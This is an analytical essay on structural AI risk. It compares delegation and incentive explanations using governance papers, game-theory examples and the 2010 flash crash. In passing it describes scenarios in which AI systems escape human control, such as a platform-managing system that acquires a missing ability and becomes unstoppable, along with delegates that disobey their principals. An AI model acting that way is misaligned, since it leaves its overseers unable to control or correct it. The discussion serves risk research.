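# Structural AI risk as failed delegation from many people to many AI systems

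## The claim and its background

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the situation in which people and AI systems act, and would remain if any one of them behaved differently. Researchers in AI governance usually list it alongside two more familiar dangers, misuse (someone turns a system to a harmful end) and accidents (a system does something its makers did not intend). Structural harms often lack a culpable actor, meaning someone whose intent or negligence makes them blameworthy, which makes these harms hard to explain. One proposed explanation is that many people delegate tasks to many AI systems, and the systems, or the people behind them, coordinate badly. An older explanation is that incentives and competition make harmful choices sensible for each person who makes them.

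A harm of this kind need not involve AI. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives an example from the First World War. European armies in 1914 moved by rail, on timetables that interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On a prominent reading of the war's origins, this constraint helped turn a crisis of mostly defensive decisions and mutual uncertainty into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war while running as their engineers had planned and without anyone misusing them.

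In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave a more everyday example. A patient needs to see a neurologist. One person books the appointment, another tells the doctor about it, and a third, who should have cleared it with the insurer, is off that day. The patient turns up and later gets a large bill. The patient could have phoned the insurer, and the doctor could have noticed the missing authorisation. Nobody wanted this result, and Critch concludes that "it's no one in particular's fault".

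The railway story can be explained by incentives and the clinic story by delegation. In 1914 each government had a reason to mobilise early, and those reasons created the danger. At the clinic nobody gained from the failure. A task was missed because responsibility for it was split among several people. People who talk about harms without a culprit often have both kinds of explanation in mind.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

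By 2019 most writers on AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse covered unethical uses, such as political deepfakes or drones that serve as flying bombs. Accidents covered unintended behaviour, and the standard example was a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the guilty. Often the chain is much longer, and a government could intervene at many earlier points.

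They distinguish the perspectives by what would have to change to prevent the harm. Someone worried about misuse would change a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, while someone worried about accidents would want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, a single agent could have cut the risk substantially by behaving differently. The structural perspective rests on the assumption that in many situations changing one agent would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

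Because the test refers to the "level of risk", it can class a harm as structural even where some individual could have stopped the particular event. Keeping one skier off the mountain might prevent this particular avalanche, but the slope would be just as steep and the next skier could set one off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe then distinguish two directions of influence. In one, AI can change the structure in which people decide, so that even competent and well-meaning decision-makers come under pressure to take costly or risky steps. For example, it might blur the difference between defensive and offensive moves, open new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or make a contest look winner-take-all. Their examples include nuclear deterrence and cyber operations, where AI that helped attackers more than defenders would give states more reason to break into each other's networks first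 and to escalate quickly in a crisis. Their economic examples include monopoly (if AI favours firms that are already large), displaced workers and the erosion of privacy. All of this could happen without an accident or obvious misuse.

Structure also affects AI. Existing pressures can produce harms that at first look like accidents, as when Uber's engineers, anxious about competitors and a new chief executive, compromised safety before the company's fatal self-driving crash in 2018. Military planners face similar pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an operational advantage from machine speed. He knew about the risk of accidents but worried about being slower than the other side.

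Because of this second direction, a harm with a structural cause can also be someone's fault. The delegation explanation is meant only for structural harms that are no one's fault, a narrower set than Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered.

They offered structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. Other writers soon made it a third category. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of risk methods from other safety-critical industries, presents accident, misuse and structural risk as the "most high-level typology" of catastrophic risk from AI. The other categories have changed too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Under the 2019 definition, both would have been accidents because both are unintended behaviour. Risks seen from a structural perspective need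 not share a mechanism, but once structural risk is treated as a class of harms, it is natural to ask what those harms have in common. "Failed delegation" is one candidate answer.

### The delegation grid

The vocabulary of delegation comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction and which technical work might prevent it. ARCHES describes the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which humans who want something done hand responsibility for the task to one or more systems. It calls whoever delegates a "stakeholder", where economists would say "principal". The word "delegation" is appealing partly because it leaves the humans as the responsible party and does not require anyone to think of the software as having a point of view.

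Critch gave a further reason in the Future of Life Institute interview. The more common term, "alignment", suggests that humanity is one big agent, AI is another, and the task is to make AI do what humanity wants. But people want different things. Some would accept a 1% chance of death to double their lifespan and others would refuse, so there is no single set of wishes for a system to match.

Krueger and Critch classify delegation by the number of principals and the number of systems, always listing principals first. Below is one everyday example of each combination.

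| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One principal** | Single/single: a person lets an email program write and send messages | Single/multi: a farmer runs separate systems for watering, spraying and harvesting |
| **Many principals** | Multi/single: a family shares one voice assistant | Multi/multi: Uber's and Waymo's driverless cars use the same streets |

Where a case falls in the grid depends partly on how one counts the people and AI systems involved. By "AI system" Critch and Krueger mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, regardless of whether the units cooperate or their makers cooperated, so the term covers both a simple decision tool and a whole society of machines. A single principal may be one person or an institution united enough to be modeled as a person, and they leave open when an institution meets that condition. In the interview,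 Critch said that one can regard all the self-driving cars in the world as one big system with several stakeholders. That would move the cars from multi/multi to multi/single, even though the cars themselves would be unchanged. Anyone who calls a harm a multi/multi failure should therefore explain why they count the people and systems as they do.

Delegation of any kind needs three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to it what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for instance by shutting the system down, repairing it or dismantling it. Critch explains these abilities with the example of Alice, who delegates to Bob. Alice first needs information from Bob about what he can and cannot do, and then has to explain to him what she wants.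 If that exchange goes wrong, she must be able to take the job back, as someone would who found their email account sending out spam and closed it.

Critch and Krueger treat control separately from instruction, even though "switch off" might seem to be an instruction, because shutting a system down has to override anything typed into it. They also expect better comprehension to help with instruction, and both to help with control, though neither makes control unnecessary.

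With several principals, it becomes hard to say what it means to understand, instruct or control AI systems. Critch asks, but does not settle, whether a group understands a system if each member does, or whether the members must also be able to hold a productive meeting about it. Control raises a similar problem. The internet, for example, has no owner, and nobody has a legitimate and easy way to turn it off. Each person can understand, instruct and stop their own system even if nobody understands or can stop the systems in combination.

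Critch and Krueger give a reason to worry about many principals and many systems even though making one system do what one person wants is still hard. Their multiplicity thesis is that soon after single/single delegation to a powerful system works, there will probably be incentives to increase the number of both principals and systems. Suppose that a small team builds a powerful AI system and can direct it successfully. Outsiders will see how much it can do and will want to own it or share control of it. The builders may also disagree over its use, particularly if they never discussed the matter because they doubted they would succeed. Either development turns one principal into several. The number of systems also grows, because the builders can make money by selling copies, and rival research groups, having seen what is possible, have commercial and intellectual reasons to reproduce the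 system.

This argument rests on motives, not data, and its claim that AI systems will multiply is stronger than its claim that control of them will be shared. Software is easy to copy and a demonstrated capability attracts imitators, so the first claim is hard to doubt. The second is less certain because an owner can refuse to share control. But copies sold to different buyers bring in many principals anyway, so multi/multi delegation does not depend on owners sharing control. One reply is that the first system should be made powerful enough to stop anyone else from building another. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch grants that the logic is valid but calls the plan politically and socially "crazy" because it would alienate everyone whose cooperation one needs.

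A company cannot sell a powerful system unless it can get the system to do what a customer wants. He therefore also concludes that as soon as someone solves single/single delegation, the technology will move from the laboratory into the economy, and the time to prepare for many principals and many systems will have run out.

### A weak and a strong form of the claim

There are two claims one might build on the grid, and they need very different evidence.

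The weak form of the claim is that failures of multi/multi delegation are one kind of structural harm. A single convincing case establishes it. The strong form is that structural harm in general is best understood as failed multi/multi delegation, so when nobody is to blame, we should look for a set of principals whose systems fit together badly. Structural harms in which nobody delegated anything would count against the strong form, as would harms that require only one principal and one system. The strong form would also be weakened if every case involved many principals and many systems but their incentives explained the harm just as well without mentioning delegation.

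Critch and Krueger accept something close to the weak form. One of their routes to extinction is the development of a dangerous AI technology for which no single team is mainly responsible. In their example, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online platform for machine learning but lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the time Group B publishes an open-source algorithm, Group A's system learns about it and uses it to acquire the missing ability. The result is a technology that transforms the Earth and that no group of humans can stop. Critch and Krueger also bring the other explanation into this example, writing that some members of each group may have seen the danger and carried on because local incentives favoured it, much as countries go on emitting carbon.

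ARCHES does not make the strong form of the claim. It is about human extinction, so it leaves out most of the harms that people call structural, such as higher prices, lost jobs and markets that stop working. Critch and Krueger also list unsafe races between AI developers separately, as a hazardous social condition that makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and they describe those races in terms of competitive incentives. They also decline to predict that multi/multi delegation will go badly. They cite the flash crash of 2010 as a warning about interacting algorithms, but they give the Montreal Protocol as a more encouraging example, since governments signed it in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer. They instead defend the value judgement that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before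 the world needs the answers.

Speaking for himself in the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch went further. He said that existential risk, by which he means extinction, is most likely to come from externalities between systems that don't interact well enough because their designers or stakeholders differed. (An externality is a cost that someone's action imposes on others, as when a commuter's car pollutes everyone's air.) He also thought that most of the likeliest risks are ones for which no one in particular is responsible, but admitted that these are hard to define and that he did not know how to solve them.

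This is the closest either of them comes to the strong form, but it still falls short. It concerns only extinction, and it is a judgement about where the probability lies rather than a theory of what structural harm is. The mechanism Critch describes is again partly one of incentives, since the commuter gets the benefit of polluting while everybody shares the harm. When the interviewer suggested that multi/multi delegation was therefore the important place to look, Critch qualified the point. He answered that a house made of clay falls down more easily than one made of wood, so someone who wants a sound house may do well to begin by studying the material, which in this case means single/single delegation.

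### Google DeepMind's definition

The most explicit link between the two vocabularies is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning systems that match very skilled adults across most non-physical tasks. The paper identifies four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its short definition of structural risks is harms from the interaction of multiple people, organisations or AI systems that no one could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Dafoe is a co-author, and the definition clearly resembles the counterfactual test of 2019.

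The same work later gives a fuller version with two conditions. The first is that no human and no AI intends the harm, which separates structural risk from misuse and misalignment. The second is that the cause extends over enough time that people in principle have plenty of opportunity to counteract it. This separates structural risk from mistakes, in which a short sequence of outputs does the damage before the surrounding circumstances can change.

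The two versions cover slightly different harms. A sudden market crash caused by competing algorithms easily meets the short definition. Whether it meets the fuller one depends on what counts as the cause. People have little time to act during the minutes of trading, but plenty during the years in which the market comes to rely on fast algorithms. Shah and colleagues do not present their four areas as a strict classification, and they say that the areas overlap and leave gaps. They also treat structural risks as outside the scope of their paper, because such risks often call for new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot supply, so they did not need a more precise definition. But anyone who uses their definition to test a theory of structural harm has to choose a version.

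They make the link to the grid in a footnote, where they cite Critch and Krueger and write that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment" would be primarily structural risks in their own terminology. (Critch says in his interview that he seldom uses that phrase, because it is unclear what the values of many different stakeholders would be.) The footnote is good support for the weak form. It doesn't support the strong form, because it leaves open how many structural harms are multi/multi failures.

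Shah and colleagues' own examples suggest that many structural risks are not failures of delegation from many people to many AI systems. AI companions may draw a person away from more genuine relationships, which involves only one person and one system. People may lose their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work, even if it carries out every instruction faultlessly. If everyone relies on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions, society's values may become fixed. This involves many people, but the problem arises because they share one assistant. Shah and colleagues also list the possibility that AI systems are conscious, which raises the question of how people ought to treat them and is unrelated to whether tasks are delegated correctly. Other examples fit the description much better, especially the gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political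 and economic responsibilities.

A defender of the strong form could reply that the list includes too much, because loneliness or a lost sense of achievement is not structural in any useful sense. This objection has some force, since one person's attachment to a chatbot does not seem to meet a definition that refers to multiple people, organisations or AI systems. But excluding such cases because they do not involve multi/multi delegation would make the strong form true by definition. The defender needs an independent reason to exclude them, and even then would have shown only that structural harms and multi/multi failures tend to occur together, not that delegation explains the harms. In their overview of the four areas, Shah and colleagues instead name "Incentives, culture, etc." as the key driver of structural risk.

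## Incentives and delegation as rival explanations

Incentives and poor delegation can both explain the same events, so it helps to imagine changing one while the other stays fixed. If the harm would remain when every AI system served its principal perfectly under the same incentives, poor delegation is a weak explanation of it. Incentives are likewise a weak explanation if the harm would remain after the incentives improved but the systems stayed the same.

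The incentives question is informative only if the imagined change is modest and removes the particular gain that led people to the harmful choice, since a large enough fine would stop almost anything. "Served its principal perfectly" is ambiguous. It could mean only that each system does what its own principal wants, or that the systems also work well together. Three small games show why the difference matters.

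### Two firms and human review

Imagine two competing firms that each use AI to run their business. Each firm can keep people reviewing the AI's decisions (H) or automate fully (A), and it leaves this choice to an AI delegate. The table gives each firm's profit in two versions of the situation.

| | Dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep review (HH) | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one automates | 4 for the automator, 0 for the other | 3 for the automator, 0 for the other |
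| Both automate (AA) | 1 each | 2 each |

In the dilemma, a firm whose competitor keeps human review gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by automating. If the competitor automates, the firm gets 0 with review and 1 without it. Automating is better in both cases, so two perfectly faithful delegates both automate, and each firm gets 1 when it could have had 3. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. The harm occurs even though both delegates are faithful, but changing the incentives can prevent it. With a fine of 1.5 for automating, a firm that automates alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by keeping review. If its competitor automates, the firm gets −0.5 by automating too, less than the 0 it would get with review. The same delegates would therefore keep human review.

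Less obedient delegates would help these firms. Suppose each firm tells its delegate to automate and each delegate independently disobeys one time in five. Each firm's expected profit is then 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.16 × 0 + 0.04 × 3 = 1.40, compared with 1 if the delegates always obey.

In the assurance game, each firm does best by matching its competitor. HH and AA are both Nash equilibria, since neither firm gains by switching alone, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the competitor keeps review with probability p, review brings 4p on average and automation brings 3p + 2(1 − p), so review is better only when p is above two-thirds. Two obedient delegates that cannot communicate may both automate out of caution, which leaves each firm with 2 instead of 4. If they can talk, they can agree on HH, and neither then has a reason to break the agreement.

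However, a firm that intends to automate has a reason to promise review falsely, because it gets 3 rather than 2 if its competitor keeps review. Delegates that can check each other's instructions will therefore do better than delegates that only exchange promises.

This game is the best case for the delegation account. The firms lose money only because they fail to cooperate, and fixing this doesn't require changing the payoffs. A fine would also work. A fine above 2 makes review the better choice whatever the competitor does, and a smaller one reduces how confident a firm must be in its competitor to choose review. When either change would remove the harm, we cannot use the two questions to tell which account is correct, and the choice between the changes depends on their cost.

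Suppose the firms have agreed on HH and each delegate disobeys the instruction to play H one time in five. Both obey 64% of the time. Each firm's expected profit is 0.64 × 4 + 0.16 × 0 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.04 × 2 = 3.12, which is 0.88 less than if both delegates always obeyed. This is a control failure, and if the delegates disobey at random, a fine on automation will not make them stop.

But incentives still affect whether either firm would pay for the repair. If one firm makes its delegate fully reliable while the other's still errs, its expected profit rises from 3.12 to 3.20 and its competitor's rises from 3.12 to 3.80. At a price of 0.5, neither firm would buy the repair, whatever the other did, although both would be better off if both bought it (3.50 each). The unreliable delegates therefore cause the loss, and a social dilemma explains why neither firm replaces them.

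In the last case, automation becomes cheaper, so AA in the assurance game now brings each firm 5 instead of 2, but each firm that automates costs an outsider 6. Firms that began with human review might have stuck with it, since a firm that automates alone still gets only 3, but delegates that communicate well will agree to automate together. The firms then gain 2 between them and the outsider loses 12. Every system obeyed its principal, and the harm came from the systems' perfect cooperation. If the law made each firm pay the 6, both would go back to human review.

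A defender of the delegation account could say that the outsider should have been a principal too, perhaps represented by a government. That may be right about who deserves a say, but a defender who explains the harm this way concedes that it came from an externality, like the pollution from the commuter's car.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) expresses these distinctions mathematically. A delegation game has two sets of payoffs for the same choices, one for the AI systems (the agents) and one for their principals. Each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act.

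In their example, two driverless cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The motorway is better for a car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. The passengers' payoffs differ from the cars' because the first passenger would prefer the beachfront road. With both cars on the motorway, the passengers get 2 and 3, a total of 5. If the first car took the beachfront, they would get 4 and 6, a total of 10. Most of this loss occurs because the first car's payoffs don't match its passenger's.

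The example shows a control problem, but two cars that each had exactly the same goals as their own passengers could still get in each other's way. Sourbut and colleagues therefore separate control from cooperation and divide each into alignment (what the agents' goals are) and capabilities (how well the agents achieve them).

| | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | How close an agent comes to its best response to what the others do |
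| **Cooperation** | How close each agent's preferences are to the welfare of all the agents | How far the agents get beyond their worst equilibrium, towards their best joint result |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. An agent's preferences are compared with its principal's by rescaling both sets of payoffs, because different numbers can express the same preferences, and then measuring the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and exactly opposite ones score 0. With a simplified version of the distance, the first car scores one-third and the second five-sixths. Individual capability is how far an agent gets from its worst possible response to its best one, so an agent that gets nine-tenths of the way scores 0.9. The four measures are independent, so any three can be fixed while the fourth takes any value.

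They then prove that good control is not enough. In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, principals with perfectly faithful and competent agents can lose almost the whole difference between the best and worst conceivable welfare (the firms in the dilemma above lose half of it). They also construct a game in which perfect play gives everyone the ideal result, but slightly imperfect play can leave the agents close to the worst one. Small errors do less harm in many other games, so the proof shows that they can compound, not that they usually do.

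Their main theorem sets an upper limit on the principals' loss, measured as the gap between the best average welfare they could have had and what they get. In simplified form:

loss ≤ misalignment + r × [agents' mistakes + (1 − C) × (best welfare − worst equilibrium welfare)] + remainder

C is the agents' collective capability, and r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. The remainder covers cases in which the agents' bargain weights the principals differently than the welfare measure does. Because these weights can differ, perfect scores for individual alignment and both kinds of capability guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

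If the two firms' delegates are obedient and make no mistakes, only the theorem's term with C is left. The limit is then (1 − C) × (4 − 2) in the assurance game and (1 − C) × (3 − 1) in the dilemma. These are equal, even though talking solves only the assurance game, because Sourbut and colleagues deliberately leave open how agents achieve cooperation. They list "commitments, communications, norms, institutions" among the possible means. A treaty that bound both firms to human review would count as a high value of C.

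This is a sensible way to measure how much welfare the principals lose, but it cannot settle which account explains the loss, because it classes a failure to overcome bad incentives as a lack of cooperative capability. Sourbut and colleagues consider an alternative that treats the agents' ability to coordinate as part of the game. On that view, agents in a true Prisoner's Dilemma can do no better than defect, and better cooperators would not have been in one. Sourbut and colleagues reject this approach because it mixes up what agents want with how well they work together, but the incentive account treats the dilemma in a similar way.

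They also claim that solving all four problems is, in general, necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. This can hold only for the principals, since the theorem does not include anyone else's welfare, such as the outsider's loss of 12.

To test the results, they generated random games with about ten outcomes, held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, using 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which they thought was because coordinating is easy in small games. The general pattern held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, though the theoretical limit became looser. When they separately tried to estimate the measures from observed play, they found alignment far easier to infer than capability. An observer who sees only what the agents did may never learn what else they could have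 done, so it would also be hard to tell in a real case whether the AI systems could have cooperated better.

These simulations involve no real AI products or people, but behavioural experiments give some evidence that delegation itself makes a difference. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people programmed agents to play for them in a game where a group must reach a shared target. Those who delegated kept aiming for the target and seemed less affected by a bad first round than people who played for themselves. But *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a wider review, finds that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation, and that the result depends on the agent's strategy, users' expectations and the incentives. So the experiments don't support an account based only on the systems or only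 on the incentives.

### Structure as a kind of cause

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, reject the debate's assumption so far that structural harms form a class that needs an explanation. They return to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structure as a perspective and define structural causes as incentives that make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. They consider this essentially the same idea as Critch's robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same end whoever carries out the steps. Since one can look for such incentives behind any risk, they think it makes sense to ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much improving incentives would reduce it compared with other measures, but not what share of AI risk is structural.

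They still keep Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence, but stress that both overlap with accidents and misuse. For example, researchers who want publications might release a model that other people use for misinformation. Those people are misusing the model, but they have it partly because of the pressure to publish.

Clarke later wrote, in the discussion below the post, that even these distinctions now seemed mostly to add confusing abstraction. Things can go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a mixture. One could call a harm structural if it is "mostly" due to incentives, but he did not know what "mostly" would mean.

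In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "Like climate change". This comparison seems to favor incentives as the explanation, even though Krueger helped devise the delegation grid. Climate change is the textbook case of costs that fall on other people, and it can happen without any AI system failing.

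If Clarke and Whittlestone are right, the strong form of the delegation claim is badly posed, because there is no separate class of harms for delegation to explain. The systems question and the incentives question still apply, since one can ask them about an accident or an attack as easily as about a market failure. But their definition is too narrow, because it counts only incentives as structural causes. That excludes the clinic from Critch's interview, where nobody gained from the missed authorisation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses three historical technological disasters to argue that organisations can drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety procedure. If so, habits and routines can also be structural causes.

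A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post raises a different problem with the idea of a harm without a culprit. It lists five degrees of culpability that lawyers distinguish: intent, "oblique intent" (a side effect the person knew about), recklessness, negligence and accident. If the two firms knew that automation would harm the outsider, the harm would count as oblique intent, however strong the commercial pressure. Incentives can explain a harmful choice without excusing it, so many of the harms that fit the incentive account may have a culprit.

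Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, builds on the same post and keeps much more of the classification. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, he separates structure's influence on AI (the custom of publishing code openly can spread unsafe models) from AI's influence on structure (social media algorithms can change what people believe). He also adds harmful feedback loops. In his example, distrust between the United States and China led to American restrictions on chips, which created a black market and sped up China's own chip production.

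Kilian traces structural risk to trust, power and incentives, and follows each from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. Trust is a useful addition because it can change the outcome of the assurance game, where a firm keeps human review only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its competitor will. A loss of trust can therefore bring about AA without any change in payoffs. In the dilemma, trust makes no difference, because a firm does better by automating even if its competitor is certain to keep review. Kilian does not make this distinction. He treats his three drivers as interdependent and gives no test for which of them produced a particular harm, so his framework is better for finding possible causes than for choosing between them.

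His feedback loops also complicate the two questions. If AI systems helped create the incentives, one cannot simply hold the incentives fixed while improving the systems. The best approach is to ask about the incentives as they stood shortly before the harm, and then ask separately how they came about.

Kilian proposes an index to track the overall trend in structural risk. It would cover how fast AI spreads, how deeply companies and armed forces integrate it, how well policy keeps up, and how dependent people become on it. He suggests measures and data sources but doesn't calculate any scores, so it is too early to say whether the index would predict anything.

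### Better systems or better rules

People who accept the delegation account will want more reliable AI systems and better protocols between them, while those who accept the incentive account will want liability, regulation and treaties, which change what people gain from a harmful choice.

Some protocols solve even the dilemma. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation among AI agents based on language models, covers four families of mechanisms: repeated play, reputation, mediation and contracts. A mediator is an outside party that players can let choose for them, and its choices depend on which players sign up. Suppose a mediator for the two firms chooses H for both if both sign up, and A for a firm that signs up alone. Each firm then gets 3 if both sign up, but a firm that stays out and automates gets only 1. Neither firm has a reason to leave, even though no one imposes a fine.

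The mediator works by changing the rules of the game, though, and the incentive account is partly about those rules. It also turns a multi/multi case into a multi/single one, because both firms now delegate to the same system. Some voluntary arrangements also fail. *CoopEval* cites a proof that side payments do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player commits to them independently.

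For the assurance game, lighter protocols are enough. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes delegates that are programs and can renegotiate. If their usual choices would lead to a wasteful result such as AA, they switch to a result that leaves every player at least as well off. A designer could also change the delegates' rewards. In simulations in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), agents that learned independently tended towards the equilibrium that was worse for the group. With an added reward for cooperating, they reached the best equilibrium more often, and in one scenario they cut costs by about 25%. But a delegate with such a reward no longer serves only its owner. In the dilemma, a firm that installed one would get 0 against a competitor that did not, so someone would probably have to make both firms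 install one.

A rule such as a fine on automation works only if the regulator can tell which firms have kept human review and has authority over both firms. If the firms are in different countries, that may require a treaty. Shah and colleagues add that structural risks often need individual approaches, though they expect much of their technical safety work to help with these risks too.

Rules also help people left out of protocols between principals. The two firms' delegates have no reason to agree to spare the outsider a cost of 12 if doing so would reduce the firms' profit by 2. The outsider needs either a law that makes the firms bear the cost or enough power to refuse the deal.

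## The flash crash of 2010: trading faster than people can intervene

On 6 May 2010, thousands of traders, many of them using automated systems, caused American share prices to collapse and then recover most of their losses in little more than half an hour. Critch and Krueger cite this flash crash as a warning that people who can each direct their own AI system may still struggle to coordinate the systems safely. They attribute the crash to competing stakeholders' use of trading algorithms, and add that such surprises could be much larger if AI lets algorithms interact across more areas of life.

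### The afternoon of 6 May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or a little over $50,000 that week. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole stock market or to protect a portfolio of shares against a fall. All trading takes place on one electronic platform, where nobody is required to keep buying when others want to sell.

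*May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructs the day. The main share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with prices volatile and buyers growing scarce, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Mother Jones (2010) identified the company as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

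The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Volume can overstate how much a market can absorb, because it includes trades between people who each plan to hold the contract for only seconds. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 20,000, it would try to sell 1,800, even though no new investors had arrived to buy and keep them.

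High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very often but hold few contracts, at first bought some of what the fund was selling. They then began to resell contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. On the three previous days the market had traded about 99 contracts a second. At that pace, the program's 9% share would have been about 530 a minute, and the whole sale would have taken two hours and twenty minutes.

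By 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the exchange, found that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second as several participants sold only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices had widened from 0.25 points to 6.5. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When the market reopened, the best offer to buy was 1,056.50, and the price then rose more than 40 points.

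Individual shares kept falling for some minutes more. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a chosen level, and hardly anyone was buying when these orders took effect. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to CME Group. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades that far from the earlier price. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

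*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records of every E-mini trade, covering over 15,000 accounts. It identified the accounts that bought and sold all day while keeping small net positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. On the three days before the crash, these 16 accounts made up about 34% of trading volume. But they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling on 6 May, long-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought.

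Most of that difference went to other traders, who could probably take more contracts because they were selling shares at the same time. Those sales moved the pressure from the futures market into the stock market.

The high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous, calmer days, when their habits did no obvious harm. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between the traders' positions and price movements barely changed during the fall. Shortly before the halt, the traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had accumulated, and the price dropped further. The researchers don't claim that these sales caused the drop, since positions and prices affect each other. But their results give no sign that the traders' systems had broken down.

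### Delegation and incentives in the crash

ARCHES defines AI systems broadly enough to include even the simple trading programs of 2010. By almost any count there were many of these programs, with many owners. The crash is therefore a multi/multi case, though it is less clear that poor delegation explains it.

This crash might not have happened if each system had served its own principal perfectly. The high-frequency traders' programs apparently already did, since they kept positions small and traded quickly. The fund's program followed its instructions, but the instructions were poor, which is a failure between one principal and one system. The fund presumably didn't want to sell billions of dollars' worth of contracts at any price, and a price limit would have stopped the program as the market fell.

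Preventing this one seller's mistake would not have made the market much safer in general, because the next large seller could have made a similar one and the intermediaries would have been no more able to absorb the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that the flash crash seemed an isolated event until prices swung sharply in the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014. The danger looks structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one agent, even if the crash itself had an easy fix.

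Better cooperation between the systems might have helped more. If the fund's program could have credibly announced that it was selling 75,000 contracts as a hedge, potential buyers would have known that the sale did not reflect bad news, and they could have got their money ready. However, announcing a large order invites others to sell first and buy back more cheaply afterwards, so the fund had a reason to hide its order, as large investors usually try to do.

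Incentives also help explain why intermediaries had so little capacity to absorb the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by the economists Huang and Wang in which staying in a market continuously is costly, so intermediaries choose to carry too little risk to offset a sudden large order. Prices can then crash without any bad news. A modest payment for holding more contracts would probably not have been enough on 6 May, though, because the intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts in total and would have needed to hold more than five times that to absorb the whole imbalance.

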